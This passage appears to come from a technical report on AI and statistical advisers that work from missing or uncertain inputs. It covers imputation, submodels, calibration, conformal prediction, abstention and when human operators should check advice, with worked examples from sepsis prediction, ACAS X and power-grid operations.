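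Multiple imputation would approach 18.4% if it averaged the risks, but would give about 11.1% if it averaged the imputed lactate values first. Because the draws are random, the same patient could also trigger an alert on one run and not on the next. With 30 draws, the adviser needs at least five 4s to reach the alert threshold, and it would get four or fewer in about a quarter of runs. With only two possible values, calculating the average risk exactly is easier and safer.

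The assumed 20% chance of a high lactate matters as much as the method. If clinicians on this ward skip the test mainly in patients who look well, the chance might be only 5%. The average risk would then be 8.9%, and there would be no alert, because the alert appears only when the chance of a high lactate exceeds about 15%. A designer who takes the 20% from patients who did have the test may cause false alerts. On a ward where the test is missing because of a laboratory backlog, the opposite error, a missed alert, is possible.

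After a lactate test, the patient's risk will be either 5.7% or 69%, not 18.4%. Showing the operator both figures and noting that lactate is unmeasured would make it clear that measuring it is probably the most useful next step.

### Working without the missing value

A missingness indicator is an extra input that equals 1 when a value is absent and 0 when it is present. The designer still has to fill the gap with some number, but the model can give the indicator its own weight. If patients without a lactate result tend to do well, the weight will be negative and lower their predicted risk. Indicators make direct use of informative missingness, but they fail when the habits that cause the gaps change. Digitale and colleagues left indicators out of their comparison partly for that reason.

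Some models based on decision trees can handle missing values without imputation. A tree divides cases with questions such as "is lactate above 2?", and a case with no lactate value must still go down one branch. During training, the software tries sending such cases down different branches and keeps the choice that gives the smallest prediction error. However, the tree may have learned from the test-ordering habits of the hospital where it was trained. Digitale and colleagues recommend monitoring the pattern of missing values when an adviser uses this method.

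Imputation does not always hide which values were missing. If the software fills every missing lactate with 1.63, a decision tree can pick out the cases at exactly 1.63 and treat them as a group. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a separate model that fills in missing results from 39 blood measurements, and reports that the filled-in data still give the prediction model some information about which tests staff had ordered.

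A submodel is a version of the model that uses only the available inputs. The designer prepares one for each combination of missing inputs, and the software picks the one that fits the case. The number of models doubles with each input that can be missing, so three such inputs require eight models, including the full one, and ten require 1,024.

Designers who want to fit submodels directly need the original development data, which hospitals that adopt a published model seldom have. Sun and colleagues found a way to approximate them from the published coefficients and a set of local records. Suppose the score behind a risk estimate adds 0.5 for each unit of input *a* and 0.3 for each unit of input *b*. In the local records, *b* rises by 0.4 on average when *a* rises by one. If *b* is missing, *a* can stand in for part of it, so its weight becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. In matrix form, the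 submodel's coefficients are

θ = β_W + (WᵀW)⁻¹WᵀMβ_M

where W holds the local values of the available inputs, M holds those of the missing inputs, and β_W and β_M are their original coefficients. A hospital can calculate these weights in advance. The live system then needs only multiplication and addition.

Sun and colleagues show that this method is a special case of regression imputation, and the two performed very similarly in their simulations. It therefore shares the weakness of averaging the score before turning it into a risk. In the lactate example it would give 11.1%, while a submodel fitted directly to the outcomes of similar patients would give about 18.4%.

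They applied the method to STRATIFY, a model with 13 inputs that helps emergency doctors identify patients with acute heart failure who can safely go home. Of 3,970 patients with acute heart failure at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 1,434 lacked at least one input. The most common gap was a blood test for BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, which was missing in 22.9% of patients. Nine of the inputs could be missing, and the group prepared 129 submodels, one for every combination of up to three missing inputs. They accepted 80 that identified low-risk patients at least as reliably as the full model. With these, the hospital could calculate a risk for 864 of the 1,434 patients, raising the share of all patients with a score from 64% to 86%.

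That is a large gain in coverage, but the full model was weak, with a C-index of 0.62. The C-index is the chance that, of two patients, the one who has the event also has the higher predicted risk, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among the 5% of patients with the lowest predicted risks, whom the group counted as low-risk, about one in ten still had a serious event within 30 days. The test set had 794 patients, so this figure is based on only about 40 people. Matching the full model shows that a submodel loses little when an input is missing, but it doesn't show whether either is safe enough to use in deciding which patients to send home.

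### How the methods compare on hospital records

Digitale and colleagues needed a complete dataset so they could measure how far imputed values were from the true ones. They started with records from a children's intensive care unit in San Francisco, covering 886 patients and 1,220 periods on a breathing tube. They divided the records into four-hour windows and filled the gaps, which made up 18.2% of the data. Then they deleted values under 15 combinations of type and amount of missingness, 20 times each, and tried six methods of handling missing data on the resulting 300 datasets. The models predicted whether staff would successfully remove the breathing tube within about 12 hours, and what the child's blood pressure would be four hours later.

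Carrying the last value forward estimated the deleted values most accurately. With each variable scaled to a variance of 1, its mean squared error was 0.41 lower than that of mean imputation. Random forests came second, with an error 0.33 lower than that of mean imputation. Carrying the last value forward also generally led to the best predictions, but the differences were much smaller, with an average advantage of 1.28% over the other imputation methods. Mean imputation estimated the values least accurately, but tree-based models using it predicted the removal of the tube almost as well as those using the best method. Mean imputation did worse with a linear model. This fits the suspicion that trees use the repeated average as a hidden sign that a value was missing.

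Multiple imputation with random forests ranked patients best when up to about 18% of the data was missing, but carrying values forward was better at 36%. The amount of missing data affected performance more than the type of missingness did. This is encouraging because hospital data are often missing not at random. However, the experiment used the same artificial rules to create gaps in the training and test records, so it did not test what happens when a ward changes its data-collection habits after the adviser is deployed.

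The way the group built the complete dataset may also have favoured carrying the last value forward. They filled many of the original gaps by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side, which makes a series smoother than it really was. Still, carrying the last value forward and random forests also performed best when the group scored the methods only on values that staff had measured. Carrying the last value forward produced smaller errors for variables whose consecutive values were more alike, so the result should hold best where staff measure often and values change slowly.

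Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, studied a slower decision with far more patients. Their model estimates a person's risk of pancreatic cancer over 18 months from age, abdominal pain, weight change and two blood measures. Despite the title, nobody used the predictions in care. The researchers replayed past records from a Californian health system as 53 weekly batches. Each batch had an average of 190,206 patients, about 152 of whom went on to develop the cancer. The table gives the averages per batch.

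| Method | Running time | C-index | Cancers among the 2.5% of patients at highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate submodels | 0.7 minutes | 0.85 | 43 |
| Fixed chained equations | 19.5 minutes | 0.79 | 37 |
| Multiple imputation, with development data added | 384 minutes | 0.76 | 26 |

Multiple imputation took over six hours and found the fewest cancers. Chen and colleagues prefer the fixed chained equations as a compromise because somebody has to build and maintain the submodels. But with only three inputs that can be missing, there would be eight models, which seems worth the work to find six more cancers in each batch. Extracting the data took 13.3 hours whichever method followed, so a faster imputation method would hardly shorten the weekly run. In an emergency department, extraction would be the first step to speed up.

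The study also shows what happens when an adviser accepts only complete records. Of the 350,677 patients in the full 2020 group, 40,300 had every input, and they included 49 of the 253 people who developed the cancer. Using the updated model on complete records alone, doctors would have had to screen 330 high-risk patients to find nine cancers, or 37 patients per cancer. With submodels, they would have screened 2,877 and found 60, or 48 per cancer. Accepting only complete records would have required slightly fewer screenings per cancer, but it would have left 204 of the people who developed the cancer without advice.

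### Noisy inputs and the collision-avoidance system ACAS X

The averaging in the lactate example also works for a value that is present but uncertain. Demand around Eastmoor can rise by up to 2 MW a minute, so by 18:11 it could be as much as 18 MW above the 18:02 reading. An adviser could calculate the effect of the switch across that range and weight each result by its probability.

Aviation has a well-documented system that works this way. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to succeed an older system called TCAS. TCAS extends the aircraft's present paths in straight lines and assumes that the pilot will respond after five seconds. As Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos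 (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain, ACAS X repeats three steps every second:

1. It takes new measurements of the other aircraft from its sensors.
2. It combines them with what it already knows to produce a set of possible positions and speeds, each with a probability.
3. It looks up the expected cost of each possible instruction in each of those situations, weights the costs by the probabilities and chooses the instruction with the lowest total.

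In symbols, it chooses the action *a* that minimises

Σ b(s) × J(s, a)

where b(s) is the probability that the true situation is *s*, and J(s, a) is the expected future cost of giving instruction *a* in that situation and acting optimally from then on. The designers calculate J in advance. They start at the moment of a possible collision and work backwards one second at a time, finding the best action at each step. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer, and the aircraft itself needs only the finished table.

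The costs reflect a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to prevent one collision. For an earlier version by the same group, *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) set the cost of a near-collision at 1 and the cost of starting an alert at 0.01. Leaving the smaller costs aside, an alert is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a near-collision by more than one percentage point. Similarly, the 15% threshold in the lactate example makes sense if missing a deterioration is about 5.7 times (0.85 / 0.15) as bad as a needless alert.

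Unlike TCAS, ACAS X sometimes delays an alert for a moment while the next measurements arrive, because it weighs several possible situations. If two aircraft are at almost the same height, it may not yet be clear which will end up above the other. An immediate instruction could be the wrong one, and reversing it would confuse the pilots.

The system also treats the pilot's response as uncertain. In the version by Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of responding to a first instruction. The average delay is five seconds, but 16% of the time the pilot still hasn't responded after ten chances. If the system changes its instruction, in one of their two models the pilot has a three-in-four chance each second of carrying on with the old manoeuvre. The software updates the probability that the pilot is complying by comparing the aircraft's measured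 climb or descent with what each response would produce. In one simulated encounter, it told the pilot to descend and then, two seconds later, to descend faster. It had put the probability that the pilot was already following the first instruction at close to zero.

Advice that depends on everyone following it can become dangerous when someone doesn't. In 2002, two crews over Überlingen, Germany, received TCAS instructions, one to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb followed an air traffic controller instead and descended. The TCAS logic of the time did not reverse the other aircraft's instruction, and the two aircraft collided. At Eastmoor, a recommendation that works only if the engineer acts at once may be worse than a less efficient one that would still work three minutes later.

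In 2012, before the first planned flight test, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that ACAS X reduced collision risk by 47% compared with TCAS and gave 40% fewer alerts in simulations based on radar recordings and models of air traffic. But on approaches to closely spaced parallel runways it gave 38% more alerts, because the designers had not included such approaches in the model they used to calculate the costs. Weighing every possible situation protects against noise only if the model includes the situations that occur.

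The Air Current reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board has since recommended making ACAS X compulsory, in its final report on the January 2025 collision near Washington. The FAA has not committed to that. It first wants to work through the technical standards with the industry, according to The Air Current.

### When the adviser is a language model

A language model has no fixed list of inputs and answers from whatever text it receives. If a nurse describes a patient but leaves out the lactate result, the software has no empty field to detect. The reply may contain a request for the result, a stated assumption about it, or advice that doesn't account for it. If the reply gives advice, the operator may not be able to tell from the wording that a fact was missing.

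Before a case reaches the language model, an ordinary program can check that all the facts required for that type of decision are present and recent. The organisation has to list those facts in advance, so the check only covers gaps that somebody foresaw. For other gaps, the organisation has to find out how its own model behaves, because a new version may behave differently from earlier ones.

One way to test this is to write two versions of each patient's case, one of which omits a fact that would change the correct advice. The tester counts how often the model asks for the fact when it is missing, and how often it asks an unnecessary question when the case is complete. Both counts are needed because a model that always asks for more information would never miss a gap but would waste the operator's limited time. The missing fact should sometimes be one that nobody can obtain before the deadline.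 A useful adviser would then give its recommendation for each plausible value, as in the lactate example, and leave the operator to judge which value is more likely.

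## Stating uncertainty and withholding advice

An adviser working from partial data should show how uncertain its output is, and in some cases it should give no advice. Both depend on its predicted probabilities matching how often the outcome occurs. The patient with the missing lactate result had a calculated risk of 18.4%, above the ward's alert threshold of 15%. If only 10% of patients given that figure deteriorate, their actual risk is below the threshold and staff are responding to unnecessary alerts.

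### Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom an adviser gives a 20% risk, about 20% should have the event. An analyst measures calibration on past cases that played no part in building the model. Here is an invented set of 1,000 patients:

| Stated risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Observed frequency |
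|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 400 | 300 | 75% |

A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the stated risk. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. These three points form a line flatter than the diagonal, which means that the model is overconfident and states risks too close to 0 and 1. The average stated risk is 50% and half of the patients deteriorated, so comparing only the averages would not reveal the overconfidence.

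The calibration intercept *a* and slope *b* summarise the diagram in two numbers. The analyst fits the equation

logit(observed risk) = *a* + *b* × logit(stated risk)

where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the inverse of the logistic function in the lactate example. Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the table the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, and any slope below 1 means that the stated risks are too extreme. An intercept above 0 with a slope of 1 means that the model understates every risk, which can happen when a hospital with sicker patients adopts it.

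The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0. Lower scores are better. The adviser in the table scores 0.218. It would score 0.200 if it gave each group its observed frequency, and 0.250 if it gave everybody 50%. The 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it doesn't separate one patient from another.

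Correcting the three risks leaves the patients in the same order, so the C-index stays at 0.74. A model can therefore rank cases well and still produce wrong probabilities. These errors matter when someone acts on them. With an alert threshold of 15%, the 400 patients whose predicted risk is 10% get no alert, although a quarter of them deteriorate.

COMPOSER, a model that predicts sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection), has this gap between ranking and probability. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* that its area under the curve, a ranking measure like the C-index, was at least 0.925 in every group of patients. In intensive care, the model raised an alarm when its score passed 0.561. If the score were a true probability, at least 56% of the alarms would have been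 correct, but only 24–38% were. This is probably because half of the hours in the training batches were septic, compared with 3–4% of real hours in intensive care. The score can still be used to trigger alarms, but a nurse shouldn't read 0.6 as a 60% risk.

### Split conformal prediction

When the adviser estimates a quantity, such as the load at Eastmoor, the operator needs a range. Conformal prediction produces ranges that contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, whatever model made the estimate. The split version has four steps:

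1. The designer divides past cases into two groups, fits the model on the first and keeps the second, say 1,000 cases, for calibration.
2. The software runs the model on the calibration cases and gives each a score for how wrong the estimate was. For a load, this can be the error in megawatts, ignoring its sign.
3. It sorts the scores and picks a cut-off. For *n* cases and an error target α, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 1,000 cases and a 10% target, 1,001 × 0.9 = 900.9, so the cut-off is the 901st smallest.
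4. For a new case, it reports every value whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

If the 901st smallest error is 12 MW and the model estimates Eastmoor's load at 140 MW, the range is 128 to 152 MW. If the switch is safe only below 150 MW, the range includes unsafe loads, and the engineer needs other evidence before acting.

The method works because the new case's error is equally likely to take any of 1,001 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 901 is 901/1,001, or just over 90%. A poor model has the same coverage (the share of cases in which the range contains the true value) but wider ranges.

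For a yes-or-no outcome, the score can be 1 minus the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. The resulting set may contain one outcome or both. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* describes a model that flags a patient for a clinician's review when the set contains both survival and death.

The argument about ranks assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning the new case could swap places with any old one without changing the probabilities. A storm breaks this assumption if the calibration cases come mostly from calm evenings. Cases from one storm also resemble each other, so the misses may all occur on the same night. Even calibration that was right at the start can become less accurate over time, which the section on measuring performance in service covers.

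### Coverage when inputs are missing

Coverage can be correct on average but too low for incomplete cases. Suppose 90% of cases have full inputs and 92% coverage, while the other 10% have incomplete inputs and 72% coverage. Average coverage is 0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72% = 90%, which meets a 90% target. But an operator with an incomplete case faces a 28% chance of a miss rather than the stated 10%.

*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) reports a simulation with three inputs in which two standard methods fell far below their target when the most important input was missing, and further below when a second was missing too. A larger sample did not fix this.

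One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each pattern of missing inputs. If 100 of the 1,000 calibration patients lack a lactate result, the cut-off for 90% coverage of new patients without one is the 91st smallest of those 100 patients' prediction errors. This works whatever caused the gaps, as long as new patients resemble earlier ones with the same gap. But each pattern needs enough cases. With nine, the cut-off is the largest error. With only eight, it would have to be the ninth smallest error, which doesn't exist, so no finite range can guarantee 90% coverage. If ten inputs can be missing, there are 1,024 possible patterns, and most will be rare.

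*Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* uses masking to address the shortage of matching calibration cases. When a new patient lacks a lactate result, the software also hides lactate in the calibration cases, fills the gap in the usual way and recalculates the errors. Many more cases then match the new one. The weakness is that patients who had the test may differ from those who didn't, as Agniel and colleagues found for most laboratory tests. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves coverage for its two methods only when data are missing completely at random. In its simulations, coverage held for all three types of missing data, but the researchers had chosen the rules that determined which data were missing.

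Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, add a correction for such differences. They fill the gaps in the calibration cases by multiple imputation, mask those cases to match the new case, and weight them unequally when choosing the cut-off. They claim coverage for every pattern and every type of missing data, with much narrower ranges than earlier methods that offer coverage for each pattern. In practice, the imputation model and the weights have to be estimated, which is hardest when data are missing not at random.

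*Beyond Imputation* (2026) warns that guaranteeing coverage for every pattern of missing data can make the ranges too wide to be informative, and looks for a compromise that uses decision trees to represent cases together with their gaps. If the range for Eastmoor runs from 60 to 220 MW, the engineer learns almost nothing from it, and the adviser might as well withhold its recommendation.

### When to withhold advice

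Abstention means the adviser gives no advice on a case that is too uncertain. C. K. Chow derived the standard rule for machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for an abstention, the machine should answer only when its probability of being wrong is no more than *c*. For example, if abstaining means a person must check the case, and the penalty for that check is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 80%.

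The same reasoning works when the two possible errors differ in cost. On the lactate ward, a missed deterioration was about 5.7 times as bad as a needless alert. For a patient with risk *p*, the expected costs are

- no alert: 5.7 × *p*
- alert: 1 − *p*
- handing the case to a nurse without advice: *c*

If the loss from handing a decision to a human, *c*, is 0.5, handing over minimizes expected loss for risks between about 9% and 50%. At the patient's risk of 18.4%, the expected loss is 0.82 for an alert and 1.05 for silence, so the adviser should hand over. If *c* is above 0.85, the adviser should never abstain. The next section calculates the loss from a human check.

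Chow's rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. In the table's example, the overconfident model's stated risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of about 19%, so the adviser would fail to hand over a patient it should have.

Chow's rule also gives every abstention the same penalty, as if the operator were equally good at all cases. In learning to defer, the designer trains the system on past human decisions as well as outcomes. The system estimates how likely the operator is to be wrong on each case and hands over those on which the operator should do better than it would. The table compares the two approaches, with *c* set at 0.15 and the operator's time left out of learning to defer.

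| Adviser's chance of error | Operator's chance of error | Chow's rule | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | Hand over | Answer |
| 10% | 2% | Answer | Hand over |

The approach needs records of what operators decided without help, and those records go out of date. If operators lose skill through disuse, as Bainbridge expected, the system will refer cases to them that they can no longer solve.

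### COMPOSER and its "indeterminate" label

COMPOSER withholds its risk score when a patient's data look unfamiliar. Every hour it takes in 40 clinical variables and gives each reading less weight as it ages. The software has already shifted each variable to have an average of zero, so the lower weight gradually moves an old reading towards the average, which is the value mean imputation would fill in.

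The software then compares the patient's data with two reference sets of hourly patient data, one septic and one not. The developers chose these sets partly by limiting how much data could be missing. For each set, the software calculates the share of members that are at least as unusual as the new case. If the share is 5% or less for both sets, it labels the hour indeterminate and gives no risk estimate. This tests only whether the patient's data resemble the reference data, so a prediction can still be wrong when they do.

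Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested the model on the records of 515,720 patients at two American health systems. The model labelled about 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours indeterminate. In the median group, only 1.1% of septic patients had all their septic hours labelled this way.

In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In a 20-bed unit, that is one false alarm every 70 minutes instead of about six an hour. But the reported share of correct alarms was almost the same, at 24.3% and 23.0%, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. If 23% of the plain network's alarms were correct, it would have raised nearly three times as many true alarms as there were septic hours. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, and COMPOSER's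 weighting of old readings may account for part of it.

Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is not obvious how nurses and doctors should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by the amount of missing data, so that a label could prompt a specific action, such as ordering more tests.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) studied two San Diego emergency departments where the model, COMPOSER, began sending alerts to nurses in December 2022. It compared 1,152 septic patients from the next five months with 5,065 from the 705 days before. In-hospital deaths fell from 10.3% to 9.5%. The study's main result is a larger fall of 1.9 percentage points, measured from the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted for the same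 five months without COMPOSER. More than half of the reported benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise in deaths, from 10.3% to 11.4%, that did not happen. The observed fall of 0.8 points is smaller than its standard error of about one point, so it could easily be due to chance.

The study was not randomised, and it had no comparison group from the same months because both departments used the alerts. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics. Nurses chose to notify a doctor immediately for about 55% of alerts. Those patients received antibiotics sooner, but they may have been the patients who looked most ill. Because the study tested the alert as a whole, it can't show whether the indeterminate label helped.

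### Warning operators under an attention budget

In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, teams write software agents that control a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a round in which the agents also had to warn an operator when they were likely to fail. The agents ran a grid through 24 one-week scenarios, while a simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. When an agent raised an alarm, it had to name one of three areas of the grid.

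The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget regained 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent could send three alarms in quick succession but then had to wait about 16 hours to send another. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that the budget was meant to discourage overactive agents.

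An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would not give an operator time to study the problem. Under these rules, the engineer in the Eastmoor case, who had eight minutes, would have been warned too late. In the alarm part of the score, avoiding a blackout earned 100 points, and a blackout without a valid alarm lost 200.

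The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures and the runner-up before four of eight. Judging by the published scores, only one of these nine alarms identified the right area, which is fewer than random guessing should achieve. The winner sent 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 in all, five of which gave useful warning of a failure. Some of the others may have marked real dangers that the agent then escaped. But Marot and colleagues found that some final alarms were well timed only by luck, because the agents had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm later.

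The group then attached simple alarm rules to two other agents in 24 scenarios, each of which lasted a month and ended in failure. The basic rule gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios for an agent that took no action, and in 10 for an agent that simulated many possible remedies. After the group added a simulation of the next line failure, the counts rose to 21 and 13. The more capable agent solved the simple problems itself, so the rule raised unnecessary alarms about them, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee. An adviser that improves at its main task may therefore also need a better warning system.

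No human operators took part in the competition, so it did not test whether an engineer could take over successfully after an alarm. The budget is also based on an assumption about attention.

### Air France 447 and guidance that came back

A flight director is a conventional adviser that uses green crossbars in the centre of a pilot's display to show how to pitch and bank the aircraft. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected and would stay off until a pilot pressed a button. According to the French accident investigators (BEA, *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009*, 2012), the crossbars also disappeared, but the flight director remained engaged. The crossbars then returned and disappeared several times as the data passed and failed the system's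 tests.

The aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift) and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died. The BEA argued that pilots could take the crossbars' return as a sign that the guidance was valid. The flight director could also return in a different mode, which the crew could discover only by reading a separate part of the display. While the stall warning was active, the crossbars indicated the opposite of what the pilots needed to do. The BEA could not establish whether the crew followed the crossbars or even noticed them disappear and return. It lists several other causes, including inappropriate control inputs and the crew's failure to recognise the stall.

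The investigators recommended reviewing when the crew should have to re-engage the flight director manually. They also recommended that it either disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning. An AI adviser that abstains when an input fails needs a similar rule for when to resume. If one good reading is enough to restore the advice, it may flicker on and off as the crossbars did. Requiring several good readings in a row and an acknowledgement from the operator would prevent this, but the advice would return later.

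The pilots also lacked an explanation. Several of the aircraft's systems had identified the inconsistent airspeeds, but the messages on the screen listed only the consequences, such as the autopilot's disconnection. The stall warning stopped working when measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and the BEA found that its repeated starts and stops added to the captain's confusion when he returned to the cockpit. Operators have to be able to see whether a blank display means that there is no danger or that the system can't determine whether there is.

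### Language models' stated confidence

An operator can ask a language model to state its confidence in an answer as a percentage. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such percentages from 15 leading models using the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing. Even a fairly accurate model can score this badly if it is overconfident. On questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always states 25% scores 0.19, while a model that gets 75% of the answers right but always states 100% scores 0.25.

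The error in a model's stated confidence depends on the difficulty of the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Subtracting a fixed amount from every stated percentage would therefore make models even more underconfident on the easiest tests.

According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models that are small by current standards (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong. Because the percentage hardly varies, it carries almost no information, and recalibration cannot fix it. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones substantially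 better.

The models may contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence reflects. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in the models' internal calculations, but almost no relation between that information and the stated confidence. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two models to a small set of internal components. Both groups improved calibration by intervening inside the models, which customers of a commercial service usually can't do. Customers can still compare the stated percentages with outcomes in their own cases, including cases with missing facts.

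### How operators respond to displayed uncertainty

Experiments on showing users an AI's confidence have had mixed results, as *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) notes. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a favourable result. People in that study first worked with AI suggestions alone, then with confidence levels added. With the levels shown, they followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

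*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews an experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. Missing data could easily have the same effect in a control room or on a hospital ward, since the operator often lacks the same data as the adviser. A low confidence figure helps most when the operator has another source to consult.

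The form of the warning also matters. In another experiment in that review, hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not make their decisions more accurate, so they must have rejected good advice along with bad. The review also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance of advice depended more on the accuracy they observed than on the stated confidence. An operator who has seen the adviser fail may therefore discount a stated confidence of 95%, even if it is well calibrated.

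*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model as adviser, compared uncertainty marks on small pieces of text, on the relations within an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on small pieces of text made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at finding its errors. Marks on relations led people to click fewer links, run fewer web searches and report relying more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. In the Eastmoor case, a detailed display of uncertainty might similarly discourage the engineer from phoning the substation.

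## Deciding how much human checking the advice needs

The engineer in the Eastmoor case can phone the substation before acting on one recommendation, but can't do so for every recommendation in a month. An organisation therefore has to decide in advance which advice its operators should check. The choice depends on how much harm wrong advice would do, how much time there is, whether the action can be undone, and whether the operator has evidence that the adviser lacks.

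### When a check is worth its cost

If nobody checks a recommendation, the average loss is *p* × L, where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong and L is the loss from an uncaught error. A check reduces this loss but adds two others. It takes time and effort, at a cost of *c*, and the operator may reject advice that was right. If the operator catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct recommendations, losing F each time, the average loss with a check is

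c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × F

The check is worthwhile when this is less than *p* × L, which simplifies to

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

The left side is the harm that the check prevents, and the right side is what the check costs.

| Consideration | Effect on the rule | In the Eastmoor case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the advice is wrong | More harm raises L | The overload moves to another line, which may then disconnect too |
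| Reversibility | If somebody can undo the action, L is only the harm done in the meantime | Switching the line back takes another six minutes |
| Time available | A short deadline raises *c* if the check causes delay, and lowers *d* because the operator can look at less | Eight minutes |
| Evidence that the adviser lacks | More evidence raises *d* | The far-end reading and a phone call to the substation |

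An operator with no evidence besides the advice can judge only whether it looks reasonable. For errors that look reasonable, *d* is close to zero, and the check takes time without preventing harm.

The same arithmetic gives the loss from handing a case to a person, which the previous section assumed to be half the loss from a needless alert. For the patient with an 18.4% risk of deteriorating, suppose that using a nurse's time adds 0.1 to the loss. If the nurse misses 20% of deteriorations and raises needless alerts for 10% of the other patients, the total loss is 0.1 + 0.184 × 0.2 × 5.7 + 0.816 × 0.1 × 1, or 0.39. An automatic alert has a loss of 0.82, so the adviser should hand the case to the nurse. But a nurse who knows no more than the adviser might miss 60% of deteriorations and raise needless alerts for 30% of the other patients. The loss would then be 0.97, and the automatic alert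 would be better.

### A month of 1,000 recommendations

Suppose an adviser makes 1,000 recommendations a month. An input is missing in 100 of them, and 12% of these are wrong. The other 900 have complete inputs, and 2% of these are wrong. An uncaught error costs 100 and a check costs 1. Operators also wrongly override 2% of the correct advice they check, and each of these overrides costs 5.

| Policy | Checking | Uncaught errors | Wrong overrides | Total |
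|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Check everything and catch 60% of errors | 1,000 | 1,200 | 97 | 2,297 |
| Check everything and catch 50% of errors | 1,000 | 1,500 | 97 | 2,597 |
| Check only the 100 with a missing input and catch 60% of their errors | 100 | 2,280 | 9 | 2,389 |

Checking everything is cheapest if operators still catch 60% of the errors. But it gives them ten times as many checks as the last policy, and they may do each one less carefully. If the load cuts their catch rate to 50%, checking everything costs 208 more than checking only the incomplete cases. The two policies cost the same at a catch rate of about 57%, so a drop of more than about three percentage points makes checking only the incomplete cases cheaper.

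Checking a recommendation with a missing input prevents an average loss of 0.12 × 0.6 × 100 = 7.2 and costs about 1.1. Checking a complete one prevents an average loss of 1.2 if the check catches 60% of errors, which barely covers the cost. If it catches only 50%, it prevents 1.0, which is less than the cost.

An organisation doesn't need an exact value for L, which is usually the hardest number to agree on. If the other figures stay the same, checking the incomplete cases is worthwhile when an uncaught error costs more than about 15 times as much as a check. For the complete cases, the threshold is about 92 times at a 60% catch rate, or 110 times at 50%. People who disagree about whether an error costs 50 or 80 times as much as a check would therefore still agree to check only the incomplete cases.

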